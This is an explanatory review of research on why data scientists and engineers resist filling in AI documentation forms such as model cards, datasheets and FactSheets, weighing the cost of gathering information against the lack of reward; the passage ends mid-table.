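# Why practitioners are reluctant to complete AI documentation forms: the evidence on effort and usefulness

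## What AI documentation forms ask for, and how reluctance is studied

AI documentation forms are sets of questions that the makers of an AI system, or of the data behind it, answer in writing. The questions cover what the system is for, what data it learned from, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Researchers at universities and technology companies proposed the best-known forms between 2018 and 2020. They were responding to commercial systems, including some for face recognition, that made far more errors on some groups of people than on others. These errors were discovered only after the products were in use.

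The forms have since become standard references. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the two most popular, the model card and the datasheet, have each been cited more than 2,000 times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes keeping any training dataset out of a data registry until it has a datasheet. But many practitioners (the data scientists, engineers and product managers who build AI systems) leave the forms blank, answer in a line or two, or wait until somebody insists. Researchers disagree about why, and the remedy depends on the reason, since a shorter form helps if the problem is effort but does very little if nobody rewards the work.

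### The forms and their intended readers

The first of these forms was the datasheet, introduced in *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their datasheet has more than fifty questions, grouped by stage of a dataset's life, from the motive for making it to its maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented, and which tasks it should not be used for.

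Gebru and colleagues wrote for two audiences. People choosing a dataset need facts about it, while the people making it are supposed to benefit from writing the answers, because the questions prompt them to think while they can still change the plan. The instructions therefore tell creators to read every question before collecting any data, and the wording discourages yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process for the same reason.

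A model card does the same job for a trained model in one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model have one. The main part of the card is a set of test results broken down by group (such as age, sex or skin type) and by combinations of groups. Its intended readers include other developers, companies deciding whether to buy the model, policymakers, and the people affected by the model's decisions.

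IBM's FactSheet covers a finished AI service, which customers reach over the internet and which may contain several models. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer itself vouches that a product meets a standard. The service provider writes the FactSheet for customers, mostly software developers who know less about machine learning than the people who built the service. Arnold and colleagues call completing a FactSheet "laborious" and want software to fill in most of it during development, which suits a form whose value lies in giving readers the facts. Gebru and colleagues want nearly the opposite because they value the thinking a writer does while completing a form, which automation would remove.

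Checklists are a looser form of documentation. A team confirms or discusses a list of items during development, and may leave no written record. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, developed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It covers the period from the first idea for a system to after its launch. Most earlier AI ethics checklists consisted of yes-or-no items, but the items in this one start with verbs like "scrutinize", because the researchers wanted to prompt a conversation that the team would otherwise skip. The main reader is the team itself.

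### One model card, field by field

In this invented example, a data scientist at a bank has built a model that estimates how likely a personal loan applicant is to default. The table goes through the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues propose. Some entries in the last column would differ at another lender.

| Section of the card | What the loan model's card needs | Where the answer comes from |
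|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address | The writer already knows |
| Intended use | "Ranks personal-loan applications for a credit officer"; uses to avoid, such as mortgages | The writer knows the main use; product and credit-risk managers know what others might try |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that could change accuracy (age, sex, region), which of them the card reports, and why | Other people: legal and privacy staff |
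| Metrics | Error measures, the score at which the bank refuses a loan, the method for estimating uncertainty | The writer knows the measures; the uncertainty needs new analysis |
| Evaluation data | Which past loans served as the test, why those, how the team cleaned them | The writer already knows |
| Training data | The same for the loans the model learned from, or at least the mix of groups among them | The writer knows in-house data; other people must clear data bought under contract |
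| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals | New analysis |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, likely harms, who would suffer them, what the team did about it | Other people: compliance staff and those who deal with refused applicants |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups the test missed, further tests, advice to users | New analysis, since it depends on the results |

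Two rows out of nine need nothing beyond the writer's own memory and files.

The quantitative row is often more work than it looks. Suppose the bank has set aside 10,000 past loans for testing, of which 5% ended in default. Splitting them by sex and four age bands gives eight groups. The smallest, women over 65, might contain 300 loans and so about 15 defaults. If the model missed 4 of those 15, its miss rate for this group would be 27%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 52%. The data scientist still could not tell whether the model does worse for these women than for everyone else. Finding out would require more data, and even the initial split is possible only if the bank has recorded applicants' sex and is free to use it for this purpose. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this second difficulty, writing that deciding which groups a developer may responsibly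 infer requires policy, privacy and legal experts.

Their own two sample cards have gaps of this kind. The card for a smile detector lists race and skin type as relevant but gives no results for either, because the public photo collection they used had no such labels. The card for a detector of toxic comments describes the training data as proprietary. However, the analysis did show that when the smile detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

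### Usefulness, effort and whose benefit counts

Many of the terms used to discuss reluctance come from older research on why office workers take up some computer programs and ignore others. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, distinguished two beliefs, either of which can be wrong. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort they think using it would take.

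Davis wrote questionnaires to measure perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, and tested them on 152 users of four programs across two studies. In one study, people's reports of their current use correlated at 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. In the other, their predictions of future use correlated at 0.85 with usefulness and 0.59 with ease of use. Squared, these correlations mean that usefulness is associated with roughly 40% and 72% of the variation in use, and ease of use with roughly 20% and 35%. Davis's regressions also suggested that ease of use matters partly because it makes a program seem more useful. If the pattern carries over to forms, simplifying a form that seems pointless would achieve little.

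The concept of perceived usefulness may not carry over neatly to documentation forms. Someone who learns a spreadsheet program benefits from using it, but the person who fills in a form is usually not the one who gains from it. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, call these two groups documentation producers and documentation consumers, and note that one person can be both. A data scientist can believe that model cards are good for the world and still score low on perceived usefulness, which concerns their own job.

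A simple inequality shows what follows. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms. Let *c* be the writer's cost of completing a form, *b* the benefit the writer expects from it, and *B* the benefit to everyone else. A writer with a free choice completes the form when

*b* > *c*

whereas the form is worth completing, all told, when

*b* + *B* > *c*.

Suppose the loan model's card takes the data scientist 12 hours to write and later saves them 2 hours of answering emails. It also saves 30 colleagues an hour each. The card would save 32 hours in total, but the data scientist would spend 10 more hours on it than they get back, so they reasonably decide not to write it.

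The people who proposed the forms nearly described this problem but did not treat it as one. Gebru and colleagues concede that datasheets impose overhead on dataset creators and may expose their employers to legal risk. They conclude that the benefits "to the machine learning community" significantly outweigh these burdens, but the community does not bear them. Arnold and colleagues saw the difficulty more clearly. They call the FactSheet an additional burden on the producer at first and expect customers to reward producers who take it on. In effect, they predict that *b* will rise.

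There are three rival explanations for practitioners' reluctance. The first is that the burden of completing a form, *c*, is too large, mainly because finding the facts takes hours. Chang and Custis's interviews with practitioners support this view. The second is that the benefit to the practitioner, *b*, is close to zero, because completing a form brings no promotion, no praise and no sign that anyone read it. The third is that some questions have no available answer, or only answers that a company's lawyers would rather not see published. This difficulty is also part of *c*, but giving practitioners more time would not remove it.

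Defenders of the forms reply that writers underrate *b*, because answering the questions improves the writer's own system. A regulator or an employer can also add a penalty *p* for leaving the form empty, so the condition becomes *b* + *p* > *c*. This inequality makes the penalty look more effective than it is, because it treats completion as all or nothing. A writer who faces a penalty only has to produce the version that takes the least effort and will still pass, which is usually called box-ticking.

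### What the evidence consists of

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest review of the research. Responsible AI is the name companies use for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability, and documentation is one part of it. The review covers 161 peer-reviewed empirical studies of industry practitioners, published up to August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies, workshops in 26 and controlled experiments in two.

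The participants are mostly American, though the review gives inconsistent figures. In one passage, 130 of the 161 papers (about 80%) included people from the United States, while in another, 38% recruited there. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, like the loan model, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings about documentation hold for generative AI.

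The group of researchers is also small. All nine reviewers have published studies of the type they review, and two of them, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, helped write both the datasheet proposal and Madaio and colleagues' checklist study. Their review is therefore informed, but it is not an outside assessment of whether the forms were a good idea.

Deng and colleagues report that studies from before 2023 often found no documentation of responsible-AI work, and attributed this to low awareness and a lack of incentives. More recent studies describe a more standardised activity, often handled by designated staff. In some companies good documentation now counts towards a practitioner's performance targets, which raises *b* about as directly as an employer can. Practitioners still report that standards differ between teams, that nobody is clearly responsible for the task, and that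 models change faster than the documents. When time is short, documentation often becomes just a compliance exercise.

The trend is somewhat uncertain because the early and late studies mostly interviewed different people at different companies, and more full-time responsible-AI staff were available to recruit for the later ones. Documentation could therefore look more routine in the later interviews even if ordinary engineers' habits had hardly changed. Deng and colleagues cite one study that avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, but it covered attitudes to AI ethics in general.

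Winecoff and Bogen's review is narrower and more relevant. They examined 37 proposed documentation frameworks, only eight of which came with any evidence of how they worked in practice. They added 14 papers, for a total of 22 empirical studies. The obstacles they found fall under both *b* and *c*: weak incentives and scarce resources, poor communication between teams, limits on people's freedom to act on ethical concerns, and forms that do not fit how people already work.

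Interviews can show, step by step, how a form came to be abandoned, and can bring up reasons that no questionnaire writer would have thought to list, but they are a poor way to measure how common each reason is. Volunteers also tend to care about the subject already. Madaio and colleagues recruited their participants through mailing lists, social media and contacts at technology companies, as researchers must for most such studies.

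An interviewer can't tell from "no time", the most common answer, whether the problem is the effort involved (*c*) or the benefit (*b*). The answer sounds like it concerns effort, but engineers find time for plenty of laborious work that their managers reward. One of Madaio and colleagues' participants said that under pressure the first tasks to go are "the ones that aren't official processes", which is about priorities and therefore about *b*.

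Surveys can measure how common an opinion is among the people who answer, but they usually rely on respondents' own accounts of their behaviour. Davis's figures have this weakness, since the same people reported both their beliefs and their use, and anyone who likes to seem consistent will push the correlation up. A later test of the same theory, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, measured actual use of an email system instead of relying on self-reports. A comparable study of documentation forms would check what respondents had actually filled in.

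Audits of published documents do that checking, and they can cover far more cases than interviews. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers some 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An audit shows which fields people leave empty but not why, and the forms' rules make blanks hard to interpret. Gebru and colleagues tell creators to omit questions that do not apply, and Arnold and colleagues allow suppliers to withhold details for competitive reasons. A field might therefore be empty because the question did not apply, or because the person filling in the form did not know the answer, did not make the effort or was following legal advice. Audits also miss documents that stay inside a company.

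Only an experiment can change one term and hold the others constant. For example, researchers could give half the writers a tool that halves the effort, then compare what the two groups produce. A short exercise like this can measure *c* fairly well, but it measures *b* much less well because the participants have no launch date, no manager waiting and no career that depends on the result. Trials inside working companies would be more convincing, but they require access to the people who build the systems. Deng and colleagues call such access a significant constraint on studies that follow teams at work over long periods, and a trial that changes how a team works would probably require at least as much from a company.

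## The view that gathering the information costs too much

*Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) describes how IBM researchers worked with colleagues who were writing FactSheets for AI models they had built. For one FactSheet, they needed to know how a data scientist had transformed the training data. The dataset had only 1,000 rows and 25 columns (12 after the transformation), and the data scientist was still available to ask, but it took several hours over two days to find the code file with the answer.

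The argument that effort is the main obstacle is based on episodes like this one. Most of the answers exist, but they are in old code, slide decks and colleagues' memories, and the writer has to find them one at a time. On this view, *c* is large because of the searching, so a practitioner could think model cards are an excellent idea and still give up halfway through one.

### Where the hours go

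Chang and Custis (2022) give the fullest account of this work in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. Both worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that leads a project to standardise machine-learning documentation, so they already favoured documentation. After group discussions with six organisations, they interviewed 24 practitioners for about an hour each and paid them $75. They recruited by contacting documentation experts and posting on social media, and accepted only industry practitioners whose current work included developing or implementing documentation.

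Fourteen of the 24 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The rest were four executives, three product managers, two people in ethics or policy roles and a technical writer. Twelve worked for companies that sell AI platforms, eight for very large technology companies and four for consultancies. Fourteen lived in the United States, and the others were spread over ten countries.

Chang and Custis extracted 419 quotations from the transcripts and sorted them under three headings: why document, how to do it, and what to write. The complaints about gathering information come under "how". Interviewees commonly called the process tedious and time-consuming, and they described it in enough detail to trace the steps a writer goes through.

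One data scientist said that to find out anything about a column of a dataset, they had to go back, write some code, run it and copy the result into the document. At the bank in the earlier example, someone would have to do this once to state what share of past applicants left their income blank, and again to state how far back the records go. Neither task is difficult, but a form can contain dozens of these questions.

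Code does not show why a column exists or what its values mean, so the writer has to ask colleagues. The same data scientist had to "go through different people to find out just one thing" about a single feature (a variable that a model uses). Sometimes the person who should know works for another company. An interviewee who built systems for clients described going back to a client to clarify a point and finding that the client did not know either.

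In other cases, the person who had the information is no longer there. Chang and Custis found this mostly at larger organisations, where model owners move to other teams or leave. One interviewee described a model whose documentation was very hard to update because the model had changed many times within a few months and its owner had then left the company. Firms documenting their older models had this problem most. Winecoff and Bogen's review also found that people forget what they do not write down during development, and that reconstructing it later is slow and prone to error.

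Many tools can summarise a dataset or measure a model's fairness, which should reduce some of this work, but interviewees struggled to get them to work together. One said a documentation tool did not fit easily into an ordinary workflow in Python, the usual programming language for this work. Another said that when tools do not connect, you have to write the connecting code yourself or do the job by hand. The data scientist who had to write code for every question also got an error every time they tried to export results from a profiling tool. People who could not program were unable to use many of the tools, and some who could program were unsure which fairness measure to choose.

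The complaints about rerunning code, asking several colleagues and failed exports are believable, but they all come from one interviewee, and Chang and Custis do not count how many others had the same experience.

However, two other studies found something similar. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company. Their facts about datasets were scattered across presentations, newsletters, emails and code repositories. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) describes a healthcare AI organisation that was writing FactSheets. A researcher there said she spent much of her time looking for the document that contained the fact she needed, and that she read through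 irrelevant ones along the way.

### The work of writing it down

After gathering the facts, the writer has to turn them into prose, and several of Chang and Custis's interviewees found this surprisingly hard. "I cannot write the documentation and code in the same hour", one engineer told them. Another struggled to switch from programming to writing a complete English sentence. Setting aside separate time for writing would help, but managers and clients often had not allocated any.

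Engineers also had to explain complex algorithms to readers who might not know the basics of machine learning, a different skill from the one they were hired for. They were unsure how much to write. A product manager might never read a long document, but a short one could omit the conditions in which the model fails. Some interviewees said they were unsure because they didn't know who the reader would be.

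Chang and Custis recommend dividing the work. A product manager could provide the structure, a business analyst could check that outsiders can follow the text, and a technical writer could polish it. They also recommend showing drafts to the intended readers, as some of the teams already did. This should improve the document and reduce the engineer's workload, though the extra people and meetings add to the total effort.

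Published templates may reduce the work, since somebody else has already decided what to ask. Nine of the 24 interviewees used one, such as a model card or a FactSheet, and found it a useful starting point that they then adapted. One of them said the template had too many questions, some of them not easy to answer, and so cut it down. Chang and Custis do not say which questions were removed. But several interviewees found questions about how others might later use or misuse a model particularly difficult, so a team that drops the hardest questions would probably drop these, which are also among the ones the forms' inventors cared about most.

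The number of questions puts people off. Heger and colleagues gave their participants all 51 questions from the datasheet in a 15-page Word document, and one participant called the number "just mind-boggling". Gebru and colleagues had intended teams to adapt the questions and answer them in stages, so this was a harsher test than normal use would be. Heger and colleagues warn against reading their study as an evaluation of datasheets.

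A trial at IBM suggests that shortening a form has limited benefit. Hind and colleagues asked nine developers to write a FactSheet for a model they had built, using a sample with 39 questions as a guide. Six of them later returned for a one-hour session with a researcher, using a ten-question version. They appreciated the shorter form but still found the task difficult and time-consuming.

The developers had trouble partly because they could not tell what a reader would need. The FactSheets were for an imagined marketplace where strangers would compare models, and developers who knew a model well tended to leave out things a stranger would want to know. The evidence comes from only six people at one company, all of whom had already written the longer version. Still, if most of the effort came from the number of questions, the shorter form should have made a bigger difference.

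### Who finds it most expensive

The same form can be a greater burden at one company than at another, and for different reasons. Start-ups have few staff, and those staff have other work to do. One founder in Chang and Custis's study described documentation as a "luxury". The chief technology officer of another start-up could not justify hiring a risk manager because the board would prefer another data scientist or more product features. Deng and colleagues' review similarly found that people in small businesses recognised the importance of checking a model for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it.

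Very large companies have more staff, but they also have many models and have to decide which ones to document. Their teams use different software, so a single template is hard to impose. The people who build products may also use a term differently from the people who review them.

Some clients of consultancies and platform companies ask for thorough documentation, while others explicitly tell the supplier not to make it a priority. Because each client wants something different, the supplier cannot settle on one format and get faster at producing it. Some clients don't read the documentation they receive, and one interviewee thought most people would rather call technical support.

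### How long a form takes

Few published studies have measured how long documentation takes, and the figures below come from small studies between 2019 and 2022. Recent papers tend to repeat that the work is slow without timing it. For example, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, call writing model documentation from scratch time-consuming, citing earlier papers as support. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations in which documentation ranked among the biggest challenges in getting machine-learning systems into use, but this ranking doesn't show how many hours documentation takes.

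| Study | What people wrote | Reported time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heger and colleagues | Datasheet with 51 questions, mostly by one person each | 30 minutes to 3 hours for most; 5 to 6 hours for one | 1 of 11 consistently detailed |
| Piorkowski and colleagues, model A | FactSheet by two people, who also designed the template | 15 + 24 = 39 hours | Finished |
| Piorkowski and colleagues, model B | FactSheet by three people, starting from model A's template | 10 + 8 + 15 = 33 hours | Finished |
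| Piorkowski and colleagues, model C | FactSheet by one person | 24 hours | Draft |
| Piorkowski and colleagues, model D | FactSheet by one person | 6 to 8 hours | Draft |

Piorkowski and colleagues' figures are much higher partly because the teams did much more. They interviewed the people who would read each FactSheet, designed a template around those readers' needs, filled it in and revised it after feedback. The hours cover all of this work, including meetings, but not the readers' time. Team members reported the hours to an interviewer, since nobody kept a timesheet.

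The extra work seems to have been worthwhile, since nine of the ten readers interviewed thought the FactSheets were better than their previous documentation. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind all helped to develop the FactSheet approach, so they had a stake in that result, but they also published the hours the work took. They say that any documentation takes time and that it is not clear these hours are unusual.

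The team for model B could start from an existing template but spent only six hours less than the team for model A, so designing the form was probably a small part of the work. Model B was in its twenty-first version and its documentation was scattered, which fits the idea that most of the time goes to searching for information. However, when the researchers asked about the effort involved, the teams most often mentioned scheduling time with the readers. The comparison covers only two models with different teams, so it can't show whether searching or scheduling mattered more.

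Heger and colleagues' shorter times are difficult to interpret because most of the answers lacked detail. Participants often answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details that followed. When they did not know something, they often left the space blank or wrote that they were unsure. Some looked through existing documents, but only one asked a colleague for help, to confirm a single answer. Participants therefore mostly avoided the laborious work of finding missing information, and half an hour is how long they took to produce an incomplete datasheet.

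The one consistently detailed datasheet is evidence against the view that effort is the main obstacle. Its writer spent five to six hours on the exercise but attributed only one or two of them to answering the datasheet's questions. The rest went on a separate task the researchers had added, noting where the company already recorded each piece of information. That task may have made the questions quicker to answer, so the datasheet alone might have taken longer than one or two hours. But even if it had taken six, the writer would have finished it in less than a working day.

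### What a year of forms would cost

A firm with many models has to multiply these hours. The following estimate is an illustration, and only the time per FactSheet comes from a study. Suppose that a firm has 200 models in use, none of them documented, and that an hour of staff time costs $100. The average of Piorkowski and colleagues' two finished FactSheets is 36 hours, so the first year would require

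200 × 36 = 7,200 hours, or $720,000.

If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, that is four people doing nothing else.

The work then continues, because Hind and colleagues intend every update to a model to trigger a new FactSheet. Assume that each model has two significant updates a year and that most of the old answers carry over, so that a new version takes a quarter of the original time, or 9 hours. The yearly cost from then on would be

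200 × 2 × 9 = 3,600 hours, or $360,000,

which is two full-time people. A model that somebody retrains every week would need either a much cheaper update or a rule about which changes count.

A firm that accepted answers with little detail could complete the forms for far less. At two hours a form, which is within the range most of Heger and colleagues' participants reported, the first year would take 400 hours and cost $40,000. The careful version costs 18 times as much, and a manager who only checks that the form exists has no reason to pay for it. The comparison is rough because a datasheet and a FactSheet are different documents.

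Whether $720,000 is too much depends on what the models cost to build. If each one took three people three months, or about 1,350 hours, a 36-hour FactSheet adds less than 3%, which most firms could absorb. For a small model that one person built in two weeks, or about 70 hours, it would add about 50%, and a firm with hundreds of those would have good reason to want a shorter form. The share would also be higher for an old model whose owner has left, because people who knew the system were available for the FactSheets in the study.

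### Tedious work that people do anyway

People do plenty of tedious work when something depends on it. Hind and colleagues report that teams in banking and other financial services write around 100 pages of documentation about a model for regulators. This must take far longer than completing a FactSheet. The firms assign the work to people who did not develop the model, and who know which agency will read the document and what that agency will look for.

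Some companies now set performance targets for documentation, and these seem to have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues report that people with such targets continue the work even though it is labour-intensive.

Chang and Custis's interviewees had found ways of getting documentation done too, and most of these did nothing to make it easier. Several were forcing functions, which are steps in the workflow that push a team to complete a document before it can move on. The interviewees gave four examples:

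- requiring documentation for the review that comes before a product launch;
- making it one of the things that a project has to deliver;
- assigning it as a task in the team's ordinary work plan;
- running meetings around a written document.

An engineer whose team used the third method explained that "getting your work done itself is a reward". An employee of a large company that centered its meetings on documents said the meetings kept the writing careful, because colleagues from other teams might ask questions about it. In both cases the facts were as hard to find as before, but now somebody would notice if they were missing.

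One method did reduce the effort. Many interviewees kept rough notes while they worked, often by saving parameters and results to a file, and tidied them up at the end of a stage. This avoids most of the searching because writers record each fact as they work with it.

Lack of incentive also came up directly in these interviews. Chang and Custis report that understanding the value of documentation was one of the most common difficulties. Organisations could not see a return on it, and they put other work first unless a regulation or business requirement called for documentation. Some organisations did not want to reveal how their models worked. Individual practitioners got little from a model card about a system they already understood, and the work did not count towards their evaluation or promotion. A policy manager said that teams had great difficulty seeing why a model card's questions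 were relevant to their job.

The interviewees said documentation helped new colleagues get started, made errors easier to trace and gave clients more confidence in a product. One engineer found that looking back at earlier work saved a lot of time. Chang and Custis therefore recommend explaining these benefits to staff and training them in responsible AI. However, most of the benefits come later or go to other people, so an explanation may not change much for the person completing the form.

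Chang and Custis interviewed only people who already worked on documentation, so their study missed those who had decided it was pointless and never started. People who have found some reason to do the work should talk mostly about practical obstacles. The interviewees still complained about incentives, which suggests that effort is not the only obstacle even for the willing. However, some of the strongest remarks came from people who ran documentation programmes and were describing why other employees resisted. They may have been wrong about their colleagues' motives.

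Heger and colleagues' participants spoke for themselves. One data scientist said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." The same person said that support for documentation would rise as the "friction" of filling it out fell, and that a form with more friction would need to bring more positive feedback. This is almost exactly the condition *b* > *c*. On this account, effort is a real deterrent, but a large enough reward could outweigh it.

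The study could not show what people would do for such a reward, because participants answered the questions as a research exercise, without extra pay and with no colleague waiting to use the result. *b* was therefore close to zero throughout. Heger and colleagues acknowledge that some participants spent less time on the task than they would have on real work. When *b* is that low, even a fairly small *c* is enough to produce blank fields.

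Effort and reward are also harder to separate than the inequality implies. At IBM, the lost data transformation took several hours to recover because nobody had spent a few minutes writing it down when it happened. If nobody rewards those few minutes, the next person to document the model has to spend much longer, so *c* is high today partly because *b* was low earlier. This is a good reason to treat weak incentives and limited resources as a single obstacle, as Winecoff and Bogen do in their review.

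A shortage of time often has the same cause. More than 120 of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

Effort is most convincing as an explanation in its own right when the information is already scattered. If a firm offered a bonus for documenting a five-year-old model, staff would search harder, but the model's owner would still be gone and the client might still not know the answer. For a new model whose builders are all available, the measured time is between an afternoon and a working week. Software teams spend that long on other dull tasks whenever a launch depends on them.

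## The view that the writer gains nothing from the form

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology organisation where data scientists largely ignored documentation templates and did the minimum when a manager asked. By 2023, the governance team had written the templates with step-by-step instructions, set up workflows and training modules, and coached the data scientists on how to use them. If effort were what stopped people, this help should have got more forms completed.

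The rival explanation is that *b*, the benefit to the writer, is close to zero.

### A well-supported process that people ignored

The researchers, all from Carnegie Mellon University, had come to help the organisation improve its templates, checklists and audits. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a governance team member worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists, and spoke informally with two developers.

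They use "champions" for people who promote responsible AI, either from conviction or because it is their job. "Non-champions" are everyone else, which at most companies means nearly all the people who could fill in a form.

One data scientist using a system design template traced the data sources she needed for her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

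When Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage has led practitioners to associate AI harms with race and gender. Practitioners may therefore see no concerns in a project that involves neither, even if it could violate someone's privacy or cause an accident. The researchers did not test this explanation.

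The observations come from a single organisation, which did not allow recordings, and cover only meetings and working sessions. The researchers were also there to support the governance team, so some data scientists may have been more guarded with them than with colleagues. The coaching reduced only part of the effort, because a coach can explain what a question means but can't recover a lost file or say why a former employee chose a threshold.

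### Useless, useful to others, or irrelevant

Practitioners who call a form pointless may mean different things. Suppose the bank in the earlier example also has a model that forecasts how much money each of its cash machines will need, and the model's builder does not want to write a model card.

| The builder's claim | How the builder might put it | What the bank should do if the claim is true |
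|---|---|---|
| The form is useless | "Nobody reads these" | Drop the form or redesign it, since *b* and *B* are both near zero |
| The form is useful to someone else | "Compliance wants it, but my manager only looks at forecast accuracy" | Reward the builder or pay someone else to write it, since *B* is high and *b* is low |
| The form is useful, but irrelevant to this model | "Model cards are for systems that judge people" | Exempt the model, or show the builder a risk they have missed |

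The "ethical considerations" section could be relevant even to a cash forecast, though the claim that it isn't sounds reasonable. An empty cash machine records no withdrawals, so a model that learns from past withdrawals may underestimate demand at the machines that run out most often. Those machines would then keep getting too little money, and the customers who depend on cash would suffer most. The builder might know about this problem but see it as an ordinary forecasting error, and so leave it out of that section.

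There is little evidence that the forms are useless to everyone. Nahar and colleagues later ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, after screening out volunteers who expressed a strong interest in responsible AI. Only two dismissed responsible AI outright as hype with no bearing on their work. Six said it mattered but had done little about it, seven followed their company's rules, nine knew little about it, and five championed it despite the screening. The researchers suspect that some of the six were being polite, but even if all six were, only eight of the 29 would have been dismissive.

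The team that filled in its templates for clients also had a use for them, but only as proof that the documentation existed. A form can also become useless through neglect. If the first few cards a colleague opens contain one-line answers, the colleague will probably stop opening the cards, and the next writer will be right to think that nobody reads them.

### Who benefits and who decides

The claim that the benefit goes to someone else has better support. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers, researchers or product managers, and their job was to get other teams to reduce the risks of their products.

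These staff need documentation because they cannot check a model they know nothing about. Several described searching for basic facts about their companies' models and finding that records were incomplete, or that nobody understood a whole system because its developers had left. *B* was clearly above zero at companies with established release procedures. Ethics staff there used the documents to decide what a product team had to fix before launch, and some senior leaders read them closely enough to question cherry-picked data or ask how a team had chosen its tests.

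The product teams that supply the information have other goals, usually set for two weeks to three months at a time. One interviewee thought a promise to add 20% to a team's main target by the end of the quarter would always be more persuasive than the case for ethics work. Even when an ethics team gets a product changed, it is hard to show what harm the change prevented.

Career incentives probably matter as well. Chang and Custis's interviewees said that documentation did not count towards evaluation or promotion. Ahlawat and colleagues found a similar worry among ethics staff, who could struggle to justify projects that affected few users and wondered how their own performance would look. But these are people's accounts of what their employers reward, and neither study compared the careers of people who did and did not document their models.

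It is also unclear how much outside readers gain. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, by Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, identifies four barriers that legal and civil stakeholders see to using documents such as model cards to advance their goals. If those readers are right, *B* is smaller than the people who proposed the forms assumed.

Ethics staff seldom have the authority to insist. One applied scientist joined a major project and learned that it would launch in three months regardless of what the ethics team found. Staff in this position first look for colleagues who already care about the subject, and run workshops to find more. Some have persuaded product teams to adopt joint performance targets, which raises *b*. Others introduced a review as an optional step and later got leaders to make it compulsory, which adds a penalty *p*.

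They also change how they argue. Ahlawat and colleagues describe three common approaches:

- presenting the work as preparation for a law, which was the most effective;
- presenting it as product quality, since a model that fails for some customers is a worse product;
- waiting for a public-relations crisis, when product teams briefly accept more interference.

One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. People who argue from quality are instead trying to convince a product team that *b* was higher than the team thought.

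The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* refers to the work that gets done under these conditions, mostly work with a legal or commercial case behind it. A product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it would clearly hurt the product's results and there was no legal risk in the near future. An engineer wanted to promote local community content, but the product team objected that such a "little sliver" would not affect its main goals. A company that chose which questions to answer in this way would neglect small groups, such as the women over 65 in the loan example, who made up only 3% of the test data.

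These are the views of ethics staff, and the product teams might have said they had considered the risks and judged them small. Some interviewees still accepted the arrangement because they thought that product managers should make the final decision and that their own job was to supply good information.

### Stories about the writer's own model

If practitioners leave questions blank because they think the questions don't apply, showing them otherwise should change what they write. Nahar and colleagues tested this with short stories about harm that a participant's own system might cause. In one story, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessibility lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who needs it.

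A language model wrote the stories in several steps. It listed the people a system could affect, including some the system's builders would probably overlook, and wrote a story for each combination of person and type of harm. It then rewrote the stories to be less predictable and more concrete, and picked the two with the most severe consequences. The researchers called the results "sticky stories", after a business book about memorable ideas. For comparison, they used a single prompt to generate ordinary stories of the same length, about 175 words.

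The researchers advertised the experiment as a study of machine-learning evaluation, because an advertisement about ethics would have attracted enthusiasts. The 291 responses yielded 29 usable participants, each of whom received a $35 gift card for a session of about an hour. Participants thought aloud while filling in two sections of Microsoft's responsible-AI assessment form for a project of their own. One section covered the fair allocation of resources and opportunities, and the other covered stereotyping and demeaning outputs. Everyone completed one section without stories, then the other with either ordinary or sticky stories, assigned at random.

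| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
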